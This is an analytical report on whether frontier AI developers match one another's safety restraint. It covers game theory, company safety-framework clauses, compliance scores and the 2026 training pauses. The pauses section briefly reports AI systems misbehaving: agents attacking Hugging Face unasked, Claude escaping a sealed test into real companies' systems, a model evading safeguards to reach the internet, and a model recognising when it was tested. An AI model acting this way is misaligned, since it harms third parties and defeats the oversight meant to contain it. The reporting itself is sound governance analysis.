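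*Coordinated Pausing* describes an older, more relevant survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that AGI developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The same respondents could still have thought it unlikely that any company would pause, and it would be interesting to compare the share who think developers should pause with the share who expect them to.

Interviewees have occasionally commented on rivals. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor from China described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and interested mainly in making money. If American executives believed this, they might worry less about a Chinese race to superintelligence. This is one person's impression, however, and the study does not claim a consensus among researchers.

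*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and which remedies are most promising. The paper predicts that the answers will be contradictory at first, with some unexpected common ground. The survey would show whether experts agree about the danger, but it would need further questions to measure trust.

Researchers could adapt the climate studies by asking staff at each developer whether their own company would delay a model by three months if its closest rivals did, and how they think staff at each rival would answer. Comparing the guesses with the answers would show whether staff underestimate their rivals' willingness to delay, and by how much. It would not show whether the companies would actually delay, and staff who know their employer's confidential plans might decline to answer or be too optimistic about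 what it would do.

### Too little trust and too much

Underestimating a rival's safety has different consequences from overestimating it. In the two-developer assurance game from the start of this report, an error matters only if it puts a developer on the wrong side of the two-thirds threshold.

| True chance that the rival is careful | Developer's belief | What the developer does | Average effect on the developer | Average effect on the rival |
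|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | Cuts safety | Loses 0.4 | Loses 3.4 |
| 50% | 80% | Acts safely | Loses 0.5 | Gains 2.5 |

The effects are relative to what would have happened if the developer's belief had been accurate. With these numbers, misplaced trust hurts the developer slightly more than misplaced suspicion, so a company that considers only its own interests has a reason to lean towards suspicion. But the suspicion hurts its rival far more, and would also hurt the public far more if a race makes accidents more likely.

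Mistaken suspicion is also harder to correct than misplaced trust. A developer that wrongly expects its rival to race will start racing, and a rival that cooperates conditionally will then race too, which appears to confirm the original belief. Andre and colleagues describe a similar trap in climate action, where people who privately favour it hold back because they think others don't favour it. A careful company that wrongly trusts its rival finds out when the rival's new model arrives, but by then it may have lost customers and staff, and if the race is nearly over it may have no chance to respond.

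Nobody knows whether frontier developers underestimate or overestimate their rivals' safety work. Firms underestimated their competitors' AI investment, and people underestimated their neighbours' climate action, but observers of the Dutch game show were too optimistic about particular contestants. Developers might underestimate safety work because so much of it is hidden, or overestimate it if they take published policies at face value.

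Correcting a developer's mistaken beliefs about its rivals therefore won't always make it safer. If rivals are doing less safety work than it believes, the truth could lead it to do less too. The effect also depends on what the information is about. The European firms planned to spend more on AI when they learned how many competitors were already doing so, and a developer might speed up on learning that a rival's next training run is larger than it had thought. Evaluators working inside a company, as Amodei proposes, would see both its safety work and its progress towards more capable models. Publishing everything they saw could increase trust in the company's caution but also its rivals' fear of falling behind.

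## Developers' written conditions and their record of keeping commitments

Several frontier developers state in their safety frameworks how their conduct would depend on their rivals. These statements are the closest thing companies have to the tables that students filled in for Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment. But the clauses leave room for judgement, and no experimenter makes the companies act on them.

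### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of model capability and the protections needed at each. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

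Anthropic's promise was nearly unconditional. From October 2024 it allowed one exception. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because doing so would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic replaced this nearly unconditional promise in February 2026 because of a forecast about its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety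 research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### Three clauses about competitors

An appendix to the new policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. A "highly capable" model here is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic has to believe | What it promises to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
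| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protections, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

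The first promise depends on a forecast of rivals' capabilities and the second on a forecast of their safety behaviour. Neither covers a case where several companies have similar capabilities and one of them is careless about safety, which is the situation that worries people most. In that case, Anthropic has no obligation to delay under the appendix, even if all its other rivals are careful.

Anthropic also has no commitment to delay when it is unsure about its rivals, because its first two promises require clear or strong evidence. It acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. A policy with the opposite default would require a delay unless there was strong evidence that some rival was careless.

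To see how demanding the second condition is, suppose "strong evidence" means being 90% sure that three rivals are all careful. If the rivals decide independently, Anthropic would need to be about 97% sure of each one. In the assurance game from the start of this report, a developer does better by acting safely once it is two-thirds sure that its rivals will. With those payoffs, a company that was 80% sure would gain from restraint, but the appendix would not require it.

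The second promise is also unclear about which competitor to match. If one rival has much stronger protections than another, matching "these competitors" could mean matching the best of them, the average or the weakest.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, states that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when no clause applies. This gives a rival some reassurance, but not enough information to predict when Anthropic would pause.

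Anthropic judges its rivals itself, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Stricter rules apply if Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals would impose much of that risk anyway. It must then publish what it knows about how its capabilities and protections compare with its competitors', and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. These rules give outsiders a chance to see Anthropic's beliefs about its rivals, but only when it uses them to justify carrying on.

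### OpenAI's clause and its counterparts

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

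Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework singled out this clause. One weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. According to The Decoder, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's management makes the final decisions. Another weakness is that the clause uses the word "may", so a forecaster can't predict the response even after the condition is met.

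OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's in two respects, though. Its trigger is a release, which outsiders can see, whereas Anthropic has to estimate what competitors will "soon" develop. OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders could hold it to account if they found it had quietly lowered its requirements. However, a release may come late, because a rival could use a dangerous model internally for months without meeting the condition.

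In 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company used them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is conditional cooperation, since whether rivals adopted the protections would give Google DeepMind a reason to do the same. But the passage doesn't specify what evidence the company would need about other developers, or commit it to announcing its conclusion.

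Meta's framework of February 2025 made rivals' conduct part of how it measured danger, so it needed no separate clause about them. Meta reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and promised to stop development if it could not reduce the risk of such a model. Once a competitor has released a model that enables the same catastrophe, Meta's model no longer fits that category, so the promise could stop applying without anyone deciding to weaken it.

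xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on numerical limits. For example, it required a model to lie less than half the time on a particular honesty test before release. To predict whether xAI will meet a limit like that, a forecaster needs to know about xAI's models and not about its rivals.

| Clause | Response to rivals | Must the company announce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay if it is well ahead or if all close rivals are careful | Only if it uses rivals' risks to justify going ahead |
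| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower requirements if a rival releases a risky system | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May adopt some protections only if others do | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | A rival's release can lower the assessed risk | Not specified |

### How the clauses compare with copying

The clauses and the copiers' strategy described earlier have different opening moves, work in different directions and define a rival's move differently.

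The opening move matters because if two companies each wait for evidence that the other is careful, neither may ever see any. In the earlier repeated game, which lasts five rounds on average, two copiers who open with restraint earn 15 points each. Two players who open by cutting safety and then copy each other keep cutting it and earn 5 each, although each would have responded to restraint with restraint. Anthropic's second promise, taken alone, is closer to the second plan, since it commits Anthropic to nothing until there is evidence about rivals.

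Anthropic's full policy is more generous than that, because the company also lists protections it plans to provide whatever others do. The average table in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment combined a small unconditional contribution with a partial match of what others gave. Anthropic's plans resemble the unconditional contribution, and the appendix, which determines how much more the company adds when rivals do well, resembles the partial match.

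OpenAI's clause describes what the company may do if a rival is less careful. It doesn't commit the company to match a more careful rival or to restore the old requirements after a less careful rival improves, both of which a developer that copied its rivals would do.

The clause need not lead to a race to the bottom. Suppose we could measure protection on a scale from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 50. The clause lets OpenAI drop to any level above 50. A rival with the same clause could not use it to drop further, because OpenAI would still be more careful. The least careful company therefore sets a floor, and protections fall below it only if that company cuts them for some other reason.

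The argument fails if companies misjudge each other. If each believes that it is at 80 and the other at 50, both can lower their protections in good faith, each citing the other as the reason, and do so again after the next release. This mistake is plausible because much safety work is hidden and companies tend to think well of their own.

### Deciding whether a condition has been met

The first serious test of Anthropic's clauses began in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in a 10 November filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". A day earlier, it had written in a published document that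 its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

The two statements are compatible, but together they make it hard to tell whether the appendix applies. Its first clause covers a company that "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and Zinner noted that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them. So a competitor can't tell from the filing whether Anthropic now considers itself bound to delay if it is well ahead.

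Even people with access to confidential data disagreed about the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR reviewed the private version and calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Outsiders can't easily forecast the outcome of a promise that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

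Anthropic also revised the threshold while approaching it. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, it would be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubled for reasons that probably included automation and seemed likely to cause further acceleration. The July version also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed overall progress by as much. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. That may well be true, but Anthropic also sets the threshold itself and can change it.

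Rivals face a further difficulty in judging Anthropic. Anthropic hoped its promises would work to the extent that developers "invest in legible demonstrations" of safety. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. If every company makes the same choice, each will struggle to gather the strong evidence that a clause like Anthropic's second one requires.

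### Scores and rankings

The clauses are recent, so a forecaster would also want to know how well the companies have kept simpler promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, including testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

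The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers scored what companies had disclosed, so a company with good security could score zero if it had not disclosed it. The results are better evidence of openness than of safety, and a rival can't use them to tell which of the 11 companies had neglected to protect their model weights.

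The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has appeared several times, which makes it possible to check whether rankings last. A panel of experts grades each company on its safety practices, from A to F. The first three editions gave these overall grades to the six companies that appeared in all of them:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
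| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | D | F | D |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind outscored the other three companies in every edition. Using the first edition to predict the third would therefore have given the right order for all nine pairs of a top-three and a bottom-three company. The order within each group was much less reliable. Zhipu AI fell from fourth place to last in July 2025, and by December the bottom three had the same grade.

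So the index can support a forecast that Anthropic will publish more about its safety work than Meta, but it is a poor guide to close competitors. Some of the stability may also come from graders using similar criteria each time. The order also depends on what is measured, since OpenAI led in Wang and colleagues' study and Anthropic led every edition of the index.

A good grade also didn't predict the most important change in any company's commitments. Anthropic had the highest grade in December 2025 and withdrew its promise to pause less than three months later.

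The record on deadlines is mixed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several did so, some of them in the final days. xAI had only a draft, which it said it would replace within three months. It missed that deadline too and published the finished version in August. A promise to publish a document is about the easiest kind to keep, so such delays are a reason to discount a company's harder promises.

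### Excuses to race, or promises a company can keep?

Critics regard conditional clauses as a way to keep racing while blaming someone else. A company can nearly always find a less careful rival, and it decides for itself whether it has found one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

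Anthropic's defenders answer that the company would not have kept an unconditional promise anyway. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member objected to the company binding itself in advance.

The payoffs from the first assurance game show why this reply is partly right. Suppose a developer has promised to act safely whatever happens, and its rival cuts safety. Keeping the promise earns 0 and breaking it earns 2, so the developer will keep it only if the damage to its reputation, or a legal penalty, is worth more than 2 points. If it has promised to act safely only when its rival does, it can cut safety in that case without breaking its promise. When the rival acts safely, keeping the promise earns 4 and breaking it earns 3, so the developer has no reason to break it.

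That defence holds only if the developer really has those preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where cutting safety against a careful rival earns 5, the developer gains by breaking even a conditional promise unless it loses more than 1 point for doing so. In both games, a developer gives up less by keeping a conditional promise than an unconditional one, but only in the assurance game would it keep the conditional promise without a penalty for breaking it.

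Some unconditional promises have failed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, citing unnamed people familiar with it. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. The promise did not mention rivals, and outsiders could not check at the time whether OpenAI was keeping it.

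Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after 29 months. The withdrawal fits the defenders' account, since the company decided that it could not keep a promise that applied whatever its competitors did. It also fits the critics' account, since the company said that the situation it feared had not arisen. Anthropic therefore acted on what it expected rivals to do, before any rival had put it at a disadvantage for keeping the promise.

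The timing also gave critics some grounds for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its security standard to a model, the company had narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threats the standard addressed did not warrant such protection. That may be right, but in both cases the company relaxed a requirement when it was about to matter.

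Smaller lapses followed a similar course. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk. It changed or clarified the policy in three of the four cases, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, which few outsiders could have compiled. Still, a forecaster should expect the text of a framework to change about as readily as the conduct it governs. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026.

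Anthropic has also kept promises. It had promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the policy did not require it. It also aimed to build an internal method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that target almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, and it had said from the start that it was moderately confident of meeting the target. Neither promise required the company to let a competitor get ahead.

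Some of Anthropic's costlier decisions weren't in its framework. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the non-profit Encode AI listed actions, including the rewritten policy, that he thought contradicted the company's stated values. Amodei replied with his own list, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It included delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting export controls. Thezvi agreed that these decisions had cost Anthropic a good deal but thought circumstances had forced several of them. If so, a forecaster would have learned more from studying the pressures on the company than from reading its framework.

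Seeing whether companies raise their standards when rivals do would help identify those that use rivals only as an excuse, since they would respond only to rivals' carelessness. In November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed legal limits on using new models to improve their successors, though he called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model this way, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, roughly a fifth of what he recommended for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A conditional cooperator with some unconditional concern for safety would behave like this, but so would a company that wanted credit for a small gesture. If rivals adopt the longer wait, whether Anthropic does the same will help to distinguish the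 two.

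## The pauses and slowdown announcements of 2026

In the last months of 2026 the leading developers paused training, promised to admit outside evaluators and called on one another to slow down. These episodes are the closest thing yet to a test of whether developers match each other's restraint, but a rough one, because there were only a few and the companies chose what to disclose about each.

| When | What a developer did | What a rival did next | What else could explain the rival's step |
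|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training | Anthropic disclosed a partial pause 13 days later | Anthropic had a security incident of its own |
| 12 September | Amodei called for slower progress and promised to admit evaluators | Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours | Little, since Altman was answering Amodei |
| Late September | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | Anthropic announced a delay about two months later | Anthropic said it had raised its own standards |
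| 30 November | Anthropic announced that delay | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day, with no new delay | OpenAI's chief scientist had published the idea eight days earlier |

### Two pauses after the summer's break-ins

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents running in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, attributed the pause to a new model, Astra, which had turned out to be extremely good at hacking.

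Rivals could see both that this pause was real and how it ended. According to Rodriguez, the researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time. They told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Anthropic's 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks. Anthropic had its own reason to act, because Claude had broken out of a supposedly sealed test and entered the systems of three real companies, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. The pause looks like a reply to OpenAI, but it may even have begun before OpenAI announced anything.

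The 13-day gap between the two announcements is weak evidence that one company was responding to the other. If both companies had been reacting only to the break-ins, and each had been equally likely to announce a pause on any day in the eight weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, their announcements would still have fallen within 13 days of each other about 41% of the time.

### An essay and the replies to it

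On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He also urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it, which would give them all a reason to slow down. If several companies later slowed down for that reason, a forecaster could not read their restraint as matching one another's.

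His plan had three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to admit whatever its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an understanding with China.

Altman answered within hours. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called the evaluators a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the clearest case of matching in 2026, because Altman was replying to a named rival and copied a specific promise. He also said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the company may have been moving that way already.

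He matched a promise, and a promise takes little effort until someone carries it out. By 30 November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay that day in which they complained of not knowing what standards rivals follow and did not mention embedded evaluators.

Musk also endorsed Amodei's call but was pessimistic about rivals. Outlook India reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If he is right, release dates will become a worse guide to what developers are doing, because a company could delay every release and still race in private.

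Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. That fits his January statement that a slightly slower pace would be good for society but would need coordination, which is hard. But according to Shapira in *Special Report*, Sébastien Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, answered a post in favour of a coordinated slowdown with a meme mocking the idea. Shapira complained that this left people guessing whether Hassabis spoke for the company. Krier's joke and Hassabis's interview answer are both weak evidence about what Google DeepMind would do, since Krier is one employee and Hassabis, though chief executive, also has to persuade Google.

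Unlike the other executives, Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A forecaster who ranked developers by their September statements would have put Meta last, even though Zuckerberg said it had already held a model back.

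Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. That incident explains the timing better than Amodei's essay. The essay may still have made the decision easier, since OpenAI's main rivals had just said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

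On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei saw some of its steps as similar to his embedded evaluators. The terms concern oversight and do not limit the speed of AI development. Trump had already refused to limit it because, in words Alberto quotes, "whoever wins AI wins". The companies signed because the White House asked them to, so their signatures are poor evidence that any of them would follow another without being asked.

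### The essays of 30 November

Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 30 November Amodei revealed that the company had postponed the start until January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the time to move technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring. Dozens had already moved, and more than 100 others were moving. The company also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

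Amodei also stressed that no actual or suspected incident prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to hold back than either of the August pauses is of any company's willingness, since a company that has just had a break-in may have to stop whatever its values. But all of this comes from Anthropic, which announced the delay on the last day of the month in which training was due to start, so rivals had no delay to match until then.

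OpenAI published its essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

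They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

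Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for shared measures of this kind on 22 November, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) noted. He conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The essay leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

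OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already floated an agreed yearly limit on the growth of capability at the frontier, so the essay was not just a reply to Anthropic. Some of the influence also ran from OpenAI to Anthropic, since Diario TI reports that Amodei praised the perplexity measure in his own essay that morning. The two companies differ mainly over who should decide. OpenAI would start from standards agreed among developers, while Amodei wants a law under which regulators could block training or release.

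Anthropic's delay therefore did not lead OpenAI to delay. OpenAI did decide to publish its perplexity figures over time, which it described as competitively sensitive. Rivals can observe this and learn how capable OpenAI's models are, but they learn nothing about how careful the company is being.

In the essay, OpenAI said it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its example was its September pause, which came "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that OpenAI can't forecast its rivals' safety behaviour well, but it isn't proof, because a company that wanted binding rules for everyone would also have reason to make this claim.

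### Stop alone, wait, or pause first

People who agree that the danger is serious are divided over whether a developer should slow down before its rivals do. Scott Alexander favours a negotiated pause. In his March 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter proposes a pause that America and China would both observe and could both verify, but the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause, which neither of them wants.

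Some people do want a unilateral pause, and Alexander criticised them in a later post, *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). He defined SURA as the view that safety-minded companies must stop, their employees must quit, and safety-minded countries must restrict AI, whether or not they expect others to keep racing. He included in the definition that its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

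In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi, whose posts on Anthropic came up earlier) summarised the argument before attacking it. It holds that a global pause would be best but will probably not happen. Without one, much of the remaining hope lies in careful companies being at the frontier with good safety teams. A careful company that stops gives up that hope for a pause that is unlikely anyway.

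Alexander thought that stopping alone makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of beliefs, such as that racing is simply evil, that aligning AI in a hurry is nearly hopeless, or that resignations do a lot to bring about a pause. He put the overall chance of disaster at 25%, and thought a really well-run version of the careful-company plan would succeed more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve the problem with a lead of six to 12 months.

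Mowshowitz replied that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He rejected the excuse that somebody else would otherwise do it. He accepted that keeping a fallback is Alexander's strongest point, but thought moderate calls to stop probably help both plans. He also thought few people hold the extreme view Alexander described.

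The dispute is largely about how much a company would change the odds of a global pause by leaving the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 5% under a global pause, 25% if the race continues with the careful company in it, and 30% if the race continues without it. If a global pause is 10% likely while the company stays, the overall chance of disaster is 23%. Leaving lowers that figure only if it makes a global pause more than 28% likely. Someone who thinks careful companies make no difference to the danger of a race, so that the third figure is also 25%, should favour leaving if it makes a pause any more likely.

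Amodei's position depends on the same beliefs. He said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though he does not believe this. He also wants Anthropic to stay in front because he thinks a leader can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he acknowledged in a footnote that a company that is behind can also raise them to some extent. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, made a stronger claim in the title of a September piece, "You can't do safety from second place", listed by Shapira (2026) in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing*. If the footnote is right, Anthropic would lose some but not all of its influence over safety by falling to second place, which weakens the case against pausing alone.

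Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander by defending a strategy of pausing first and resuming if nobody follows. This strategy falls outside Alexander's definition because it includes a plan for what to do if the race continues. Irving also doubted that companies act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

Pausing first can be worthwhile with far less trust in the rival than a permanent stop would need. In the first assurance game, two racing developers get 2 each, two careful ones get 4 each, and a developer that is careful alone gets 0. If the rival is racing now and ten periods remain, a developer that pauses for one period loses 2 points. If the rival then joins in, each of the other nine periods is worth 4 instead of 2, a gain of 18. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the rival is at least 2/18, or 11%, likely to follow. With only three periods left, the possible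 gain is 4, and the rival has to be at least 50% likely to follow.

The same calculation can include the doubt about ambiguous evidence. If a willing rival would notice and believe only half of such pauses, the rival has to be at least 22% likely to be willing, instead of 11%. The calculation also assumes that the ground lost in one period stays lost but doesn't grow, and that there is only one rival to persuade.

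### What the autumn showed about pausing first

Nobody tried Irving's strategy in 2026. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and Anthropic planned to start its delayed run once it met its own higher standard. Neither company offered to wait longer if others joined, so a rival that stopped in October would not have extended either delay.

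This made the evidence ambiguous in the way that troubles Irving. From outside, a company pausing to repair its own defences looks the same as one pausing to invite others to slow down. OpenAI's September pause had an obvious internal cause, so a rival had little reason to see it as an invitation. Anthropic's later delay could be a late response to that pause, a response to the Hugging Face attack, or an independent decision. Under Anthropic's written conditions, a rival's unexplained pause would hardly count as strong evidence.

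The autumn's events are more encouraging about how much a pause weakens a company's competitive position. OpenAI did not quantify its loss, but both companies were still at the frontier at the end of November. In September, Alberto thought other developers would find it hard to catch up with these two. A leader can probably pause for a few weeks without losing its place, and the strategy needs only a short pause at first. The same pause could do more harm to a company in third or fourth place, because investors and researchers may take it as a sign that the company is dropping out.

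### Commercial motives and regulatory capture

Alberto mentions a sceptical reading, that Amodei's September essay was marketing ahead of the public share sale Anthropic was preparing. Warnings about the power of AI do advertise a company's products. The later delay is harder to explain as advertising, since it put off the next product. Some of the work done during the delay would make sense even for a firm interested only in profit, such as securing model weights that a thief could pass to a competitor. Such a firm would have less reason to hold up a training run while it improved the data meant to align the model.

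Commercial motives could also produce real safety work, as Amodei claims they do when recruits choose Anthropic for its practices. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a safety practice because Anthropic values it, giving the company that lost the candidate a false impression of what recruits want. He also thought that even the best current practices, the "top" of the race to the top, were badly inadequate.

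The charge of regulatory capture is that established companies seek rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. Whether a slowdown would favour the leaders depends on how it works. A limit on how fast any company may improve preserves the existing order. A threshold that nobody may cross without adequate safeguards stops the leaders first and lets the others catch up until they reach it too. OpenAI proposed the second kind in November, which a company trying to preserve its lead would be unlikely to do. But it also proposed its own preferred measure, and a company that helps define the measure can make it suit its own models.

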